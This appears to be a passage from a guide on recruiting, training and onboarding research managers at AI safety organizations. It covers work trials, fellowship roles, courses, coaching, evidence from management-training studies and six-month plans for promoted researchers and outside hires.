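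The same idea would work for managers if the form went to people they had managed. It could ask what the candidate had told them that they didn't want to hear, what happened next, and how the candidate compared with their other managers. The hiring organization won't know an outside candidate's referees or their standards, so descriptions of particular events are more useful than ratings. In a discussion of *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*, about recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, one commenter points out that reference checks can mimic a longer trial, because the referee has seen the candidate in normal work. GovAI checks references for everyone it interviews in Washington, while CBAI does so only for finalists. Candidates who haven't told their employer they are leaving may prefer CBAI's approach.

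MATS's interviewees also wanted to watch candidates for longer. Three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. Yet some organizations suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though the candidates would produce less research. These organizations were mainly thinking of researchers. Four weeks would reveal less about a manager, because it takes months to judge a manager's choice of projects.

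Few people with a permanent job and a family can take four weeks off for a trial, so a trial that long would exclude many of the experienced managers an employer hopes to attract. METR's *Careers* describes in-person trials that typically last about two days, with pay and travel costs covered where visa rules allow. In two days, a management candidate could sit in on a project meeting, talk to three researchers individually and recommend one change to the team's plans. The employer could then ask the researchers privately whether they would take a problem to the candidate. A researcher already on staff can have a longer trial as acting lead.

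### Trying the work before applying

Candidates can also test themselves by working for a fellowship, since some hire research managers for about three months to support perhaps five groups of three or four fellows. A researcher who managed six such groups argues that managers see how several mentors and teams work, which would take more than a year if they joined one project after another. They also gain contacts and references from mentors at several organizations. The researcher admits that the comparison is unfair because it highlights the neglected advantages of managing and partly caricatures the case for another research fellowship. The researcher also assumes that the manager will return to research afterwards.

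Part-time posts carry less risk. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)* is for researchers, postdoctoral fellows and other professionals who want to support fellows in AI and biosecurity while keeping their other commitments. CBAI has advertised this work at $60 an hour. ERA, another fellowship programme, told applicants in *AI Research Managers* (2025) that they would "directly test" their fit for research management. That post was full-time and called for a strong background in AI safety, so it suited researchers better than outsiders.

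Some options fit around a full-time job. Mentors on Algoverse's AI research programme manage people and projects and comment on research ideas, while other staff provide the technical expertise. The mentors get training at the start and a weekly check-in, which makes this a good first step for somebody who has never managed researchers. Teaching assistants on ML4Good's short courses explain AI safety topics, plan sessions and give career advice. This builds their knowledge of the field, but a short course gives them little practice at keeping a project going for months.

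Supervising an intern may be the simplest trial, since a researcher or engineer can often arrange it without changing jobs. It shows whether they can hand over interesting work and watch someone else do it more slowly. An experienced manager would learn less from this and should choose a trial that involves AI safety research. Both should ask the people they supervised for written feedback while the details are fresh, because a future employer will want to hear from those people.

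## Training and coaching a new research manager

Neither finalist in the invented selection round was ready for every part of the job. A promoted researcher has to learn to manage, and an outside hire has to learn the field.

Joe Hajj, a participant in a 2026 residency for generalists, interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), new managers in the field typically get no training when they take the job. They learn by trial and error, from whoever has time to advise them, or from material they find themselves.

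### Learning to manage

There seems to be no dedicated course for AI safety research managers. The closest is a series of people-management workshops that Hajj was piloting in the summer of 2026 with an adviser, Max Dalton. Hajj wrote the curriculum after the interviews, so it should cover problems that managers in the field have. But the workshops are for managers of all kinds, and Hajj invited people to ask about future sessions without giving dates or a price.

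MATS trains its research managers on the job. According to *About my Job*, they discuss difficult situations in weekly meetings, and each manager also has a weekly one-to-one with a senior research manager, who takes over questions the manager can't settle. In its October 2026 vacancy notice, MATS offered to pay for professional development, including conferences. Each senior manager leads only one to four others, so a newcomer should get a fair amount of attention.

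Discussing cases is useful because many of a manager's hardest problems are rare. A new manager might go a year without facing a dispute over authorship, but could hear about several in a month from colleagues. A nonprofit with one or two managers can't do this alone, but four such nonprofits could hold a joint meeting every two weeks. The managers would have to change some details as well as the names, because people in a small field can often guess who a story is about.

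Some fellowships have written down how their managers work. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, has a "Guide to Research Management" that includes an overview of the job. For its summer 2026 fellowship, Pivotal planned for about 25 fellows, each with weekly support from a research manager.

According to ERA's account of how its managers supported fellows in 2023, they met each fellow for an hour a week and spent half an hour preparing. They spent up to another three hours a week per fellow commenting on work, discussing ideas and chatting in the office or online. A manager with six fellows would therefore spend between 9 and 27 hours a week on them, and a new manager can't know in advance which fellows will need the most time.

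ERA's managers used a standard agenda for weekly meetings, covering how the fellow was getting on, what was holding up the project, what had happened to last week's goals and what the next ones should be. Agreeing on weekly goals helped fellows notice when they were being too optimistic. For example, one had planned to use code that turned out not to exist. Managers also learned to ask fellows at the start what kind of support they wanted, because some liked being asked about their project over coffee, while ERA assumed others would find this stressful.

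ERA also warned that new managers often try to fit management in between their other commitments. Promoted researchers are especially likely to do this because they still have their old project and are good at it.

In an anonymous survey, most of ERA's fellows rated its research management highly, but some thought their managers were too junior. Some also wanted more frequent reminders of the ambitious goals they had started with. These comments are more useful to a new manager than the high ratings, which may partly reflect who chose to answer.

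A fellowship guide leaves out much of a line manager's job. ERA says there is less reason to consider people's long-term satisfaction and growth in a programme of 8 to 12 weeks. Vitae's *Leadership for Principal Investigators (PIs)*, a web page for academics who lead research groups, covers some of the missing topics, such as probation and annual appraisals. It recommends using probation as a prompt to pay close attention to a new staff member, not just as a formality.

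Michael Aird has compiled a list of management resources for research organizations. For general reading, he usually recommends notes on *Managing to Change the World*, a book for nonprofit managers. ERA based its general advice on the same book. Aird's list also links to templates for meetings, goals and project plans, which a new manager can use right away.

EMBO, a European life sciences organization, runs leadership courses for people who head laboratories. These are likely to be more useful to a line manager who directs research than to a fellowship research manager, who doesn't run a laboratory. An employer should check the dates, the price and whether the course accepts people from outside the life sciences before planning around one. General management courses are easier to find and cover feedback, delegation and conflict, but their examples will rarely involve situations specific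 to research, such as a well-designed experiment that failed.

A coach can help a manager with the problems they have that week. *Advisors*, an AISafety.com directory last updated in March 2026, lists Sync Coaching as active. Sync Coaching's coach is a trained counsellor who works on team cohesion and personal effectiveness. The advisers in the directory offer at least a free first call, but longer coaching can be expensive. INSEAD Knowledge's *AI and Future Executive Coaching* says executive coaches charge from hundreds to thousands of dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, a one-hour session every two weeks for six months would cost $3,900.

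AI coaching tools cost much less than human coaches, and a manager can use one to rehearse a difficult conversation as many times as they like. But the tool's advice is based only on the manager's account, as is the advice of a human coach who never sees the manager at work. A new manager who talks too much in meetings may not know it, so a human coach should sit in on a meeting or two if the researchers agree.

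### Learning the field

Outside hires have more courses to choose from, though most were designed for people looking for a job in AI safety rather than those who have just started one.

BlueDot Impact's introductory technical course, *Technical AI Safety*, takes about 30 hours, either in six days or over six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight other people and an expert. BlueDot has no fixed start date for the course and runs groups in many time zones. The six-week version takes about five hours a week, so a new manager can do it while working.

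Career-transition services help people who don't yet have a job in AI safety, whereas a research manager hired from outside already has one and needs to learn about a particular team's research. Successif advises experienced professionals individually, and High Impact Professionals runs an accelerator programme with facilitators and one-to-one conversations. *Advisors* lists both as active. 80,000 Hours also recommends a four-day accelerator for mid-career professionals run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Such services are needed. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

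Hajj attended the Generator Residency. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, launched it in 2026 to help fill the gap in training for generalists that they described in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. Some of the 27 residents in the first cohort worked as chief of staff to somebody senior, which is a good way to get to know the field's organizations, but only Hajj's project was about how to manage people.

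| Programme | Length and format | Terms and status |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 hours online, over six days or six weeks | No fixed start date |
| Successif | Individual career advice | Free calls; active in March 2026 |
| High Impact Professionals | Accelerator programme with facilitators | Free calls; active in March 2026 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism accelerator | Four days | Recommended by 80,000 Hours in 2026 |
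| Lateral Workshop | Three days in Berkeley, for experienced professionals | Fully funded; scheduled for September 2026, with later workshops possible |
| Generator Residency | Three months in Berkeley | $6,000 a month plus housing and travel; taking expressions of interest for future cohorts |

The residency and the workshop both make more sense before someone applies for a job than after, because few employers would send a new manager away for three months.

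Programmes for people outside research may also not go ahead. The organizers of a two-week technical bootcamp in Oxford considered adding a stream for generalists in the summer of 2026 but dropped the idea (OAISI, *Apply for ARBOx4*, 2026). Gen Stream, a new programme for generalists in London, warns applicants that it may not run a cohort if too few suitable people apply. An employer that relies on one of these programmes should have another plan.

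An outside hire has to learn from colleagues why the team chose its current projects and which of its assumptions its members doubt, because no public course can teach this.

### Whether training makes managers better

Much of the praise for management training only shows that people liked it. For example, the laboratory heads who told Nature that their training was useful were rating it themselves. People can enjoy a course without managing differently afterwards, and even if they do manage differently, their teams may not get more done.

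The strongest evidence that training can raise a team's output comes from clothing factories in India. In *On the Allocation and Impacts of Managerial Training*, Adhvaryu, Murathanoglu and Nyshadham (2023) studied 1,849 supervisors at Shahi Exports, the country's largest clothing manufacturer. They randomly assigned about half to 25 weekly one-hour sessions on skills such as communication, planning, solving problems and motivating workers. Supervisors practised giving and asking for feedback through role-play, and made plans for imaginary orders.

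Adhvaryu and colleagues measured each production line's output as a share of its daily target. Teams with trained supervisors were 7.3% more productive than the others during the course and 5.8% more productive over the six months after it. The trained supervisors were also about 15% less likely to quit.

Before the course, Adhvaryu and colleagues asked bosses to rank the supervisors under them by how much each would benefit. Training raised team productivity by 12% among the supervisors ranked lower, but made no significant difference among those ranked highly.

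The bosses knew which supervisors had weak skills, and training the weakest would have worked well. But they seem to have recommended the people they were afraid of losing, because when a supervisor quits, the boss often has to do that person's job and then train a replacement. They chose well in that respect, since training made the highly recommended supervisors 22% less likely to quit and the others 3% less likely.

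An AI safety organization that can pay for one place on a course should therefore offer it to the manager who is worst at what the course teaches. Giving it to a promising manager may help keep them, but the organization shouldn't expect their team to produce more as a result.

Research teams may gain less than the factories did. A clothing supervisor can see within hours that one machine is holding up the line and move a worker to it, while a research manager may not know for weeks that an experiment was a waste of time. The course also concentrated on skills that earlier studies at the same company had linked to productivity, so a general course may not work as well. Two of the three researchers are unpaid executives of a nonprofit that does research on this subject. J-PAL's *Soft Skills Training for Supervisors to Boost Productivity and Worker Satisfaction* describes a further trial at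 Shahi, which is testing combinations of training and better selection in 53 factories. It may help show how much an employer gains from choosing better supervisors and how much from training the ones it has.

Two trials with office staff are closer to AI safety, though their evidence is mostly about behaviour and satisfaction. *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations* (Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter, 2021) tested a workplace programme with over 3,000 headquarters staff at 20 large companies in Turkey. Ten of the companies, chosen at random, received the programme first. Participants attended online workshops on respectful communication and supporting colleagues, then spent eight weeks developing projects to improve how people treated each other.

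Staff in those companies rated their leaders 0.21 standard deviations higher for professionalism and 0.22 higher for empathy. Staff were also 8 percentage points more likely to name their leader as their main source of professional support. Workplace satisfaction rose by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average employee to about the 61st percentile. Leaders were 4 percentage points less likely to quit during the programme. Alan and colleagues did not measure how much work the teams got done. Ordinary staff also took part in the programme, so the improvement did not come from training leaders alone.

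Leaders themselves did not find the workplace any better. They became 28% less likely to see their own bosses as a source of professional support, mainly when those bosses had not taken part in the study. Perhaps the programme taught them to expect more. An organization that trains a new research manager should make sure the manager's own boss knows what the course covers and is willing to manage the same way.

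Even a short course can change how a leader behaves. In Haeckl and Rege's *Effects of Supportive Leadership Behaviors on Employee Satisfaction, Engagement, and Performance*, some leaders at a large company received brief training in encouraging and valuing their employees' efforts. The company was Lyse, in Norway, where most people were working from home during the pandemic, according to the University of Stavanger's *Supportive leaders make employees more satisfied and engaged*. In a meeting after the training, these leaders behaved more supportively, and their employees reported being 0.28 standard deviations more satisfied with the meeting and 0.18 more engaged in it. A single meeting can't show whether the leaders kept this up.

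There is less evidence on coaching. The only figures from AI safety seem to be MATS fellows' estimates of how much time the program's coaching service gained them, and those fellows were not managers. Coaching is probably worth trying for a manager with a specific problem, such as avoiding conflict, as long as somebody asks the team after two or three months whether anything has changed.

Training doesn't have to work nearly as well as it did in the factories to be worth the cost. Suppose the manager of six researchers spends 25 hours on a course. That is about 1.4% of a working year of 1,840 hours. If the manager's time is worth twice a typical report's, the organization loses about 0.027 of a typical report's yearly output. A fee of $5,000 adds 0.033 if employing a researcher costs $150,000 a year. The total is 0.06, so the course pays for itself if it makes each of the six researchers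 1% more productive for a year:

0.06 / 6 = 0.01

If the benefit lasts only six months, the course has to make them 2% more productive, which is still about a third of the effect Adhvaryu and colleagues found after their course ended.

### Six months for a promoted researcher

The first step is for the employer to reduce the new manager's research workload. Before the manager starts, they should agree on which research the manager will finish, which the manager will hand over, and which days the manager will keep for any research that remains. Otherwise the manager is likely to make the mistake ERA described and manage in whatever time is left over.

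In the first two weeks, the manager meets each researcher and asks what they want help with, what they would rather do on their own and how they like to hear criticism. Someone else, such as the founder, privately asks the researchers whether they know their priorities, when they last got useful criticism and whether they would tell their manager if a project was going badly. The employer can compare later answers with these.

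An hour of training a week for six months would match the factory course. The manager could discuss cases with other managers one week and practise one skill with a coach or an experienced colleague the next. Listening is a good skill to begin with, since researchers who become managers are used to being valued for their answers. To practise it, the manager might only ask questions for the first ten minutes of each one-to-one. A colleague could sit in on two of these meetings and note who talks and for how long. The manager could then practise giving criticism, followed by handing over work and dealing with conflict.

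After three months, the founder asks the private questions again. With only six researchers, it is easy to guess who filled in an anonymous form, so it is better for the founder to talk to each of them and pass on only what several people said. The manager should also have had at least one difficult conversation by then, for example about a project that ought to stop. If not, the manager is probably avoiding it, though it's possible that the team hasn't needed one.

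In months four to six, the new manager should take on the less frequent parts of the job, such as an appraisal, a hiring decision and a plan for the next half-year. An experienced manager can read the first appraisal before the researcher sees it.

The clearest sign of trouble is that a new manager keeps cancelling one-to-ones when their own research has a deadline. Another is that researchers still take their problems to the founder or the previous lead. A manager who rewrites people's code or redesigns their experiments may speed up the project, but the researchers learn less and the manager runs out of time. It is also a bad sign if the manager is the last to know that somebody wants to leave.

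Most of these problems have an obvious first remedy. A manager who cancels meetings needs a smaller research workload, and one who takes over projects could be limited to asking questions about them for a month. If the researchers' answers are no better after six months than in the first two weeks, and the manager has had the time and training the employer promised, the employer should return the manager to research on the terms they agreed.

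### Six months for an outside hire

An outside hire can take BlueDot's six-week course during the first two months. The employer should count the five hours a week as work, especially for somebody with children, and excuse people who already know the material. Over the same period, each researcher on the team discusses one recent paper with the manager, explaining why they did the work, what surprised them and what they would do differently. The manager learns about the research and gets to know the team.

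The new manager also needs one person responsible for answering their questions, with time set aside for it. Four hours a week for the first three months is reasonable. If everyone shares the job, the new manager will soon feel like a nuisance and stop asking.

By the end of the second month, the manager should write one page on what the team is trying to achieve and another on the strongest reason to think its approach is wrong. The research lead then marks anything that is wrong or too simple. A manager who has only learned a few bullet points about each position in the field will find the second page much harder than the first.

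Research judgement takes longer to learn, but the manager can practise on small questions. Before a project meeting, they could write down how likely they think it is that an experiment will finish by Friday or give a clear answer, and check later. Suppose they give each of 20 experiments a 70% chance of finishing on time, and only 8 do, when about 14 should have. If the estimates were right and the experiments were unrelated, 8 or fewer would finish on time only about one time in 200, so the manager is almost certainly too optimistic. The research lead can make the same predictions for comparison. If the lead's predictions are no better, the experiments are hard for anyone to predict.

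In the third and fourth months, the manager could reproduce one result from a team paper with the help of an AI agent. The aim is to learn how many choices go into an experiment and where researchers lose time, which makes it easier to tell a reasonable delay from a bad excuse. From the fourth month, the manager can run project reviews with the research lead in the room. Going to a conference or two will also help them meet people who work on similar problems.

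An experienced manager hired from outside still needs feedback from the team. The founder should ask the manager's researchers the same private questions after two weeks and after three months. Someone who managed very well at a software company may still count finished projects or press researchers for dates they can't honestly give.

When outside hires fail, it tends to be harder to notice than when promoted researchers do. One-to-ones turn into status reports because the researchers have stopped expecting useful questions. The manager repeats the research lead's opinions but can't say what would change them. Researchers have technical discussions just after the manager leaves. By month four, the manager should be able to explain a current project to a visitor without help and, at least occasionally, disagree with somebody about it for a good reason.

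Before blaming the manager, the employer should check whether the promised teaching took place. If the research lead cancelled half the sessions, the manager has had about 26 hours of help instead of 52, and another three months with a more reliable teacher may be enough. At six months, steady improvement is a fairer test of an outside hire than matching a promoted researcher, which Bidwell found took about two years at the bank.

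New research managers have less time to learn at a fellowship. Six months may cover only two cohorts, and in a nine-week programme like Pivotal's, a manager who takes two months to learn the basics will do so just as the first cohort is ending. A new fellowship research manager should do the introductory course before the fellows arrive. They could also start with half the usual number of fellows and sit in on an experienced manager's meetings during the first two weeks. Between cohorts, they can read the fellows' feedback with a senior colleague and choose one or two things to change for the next group.
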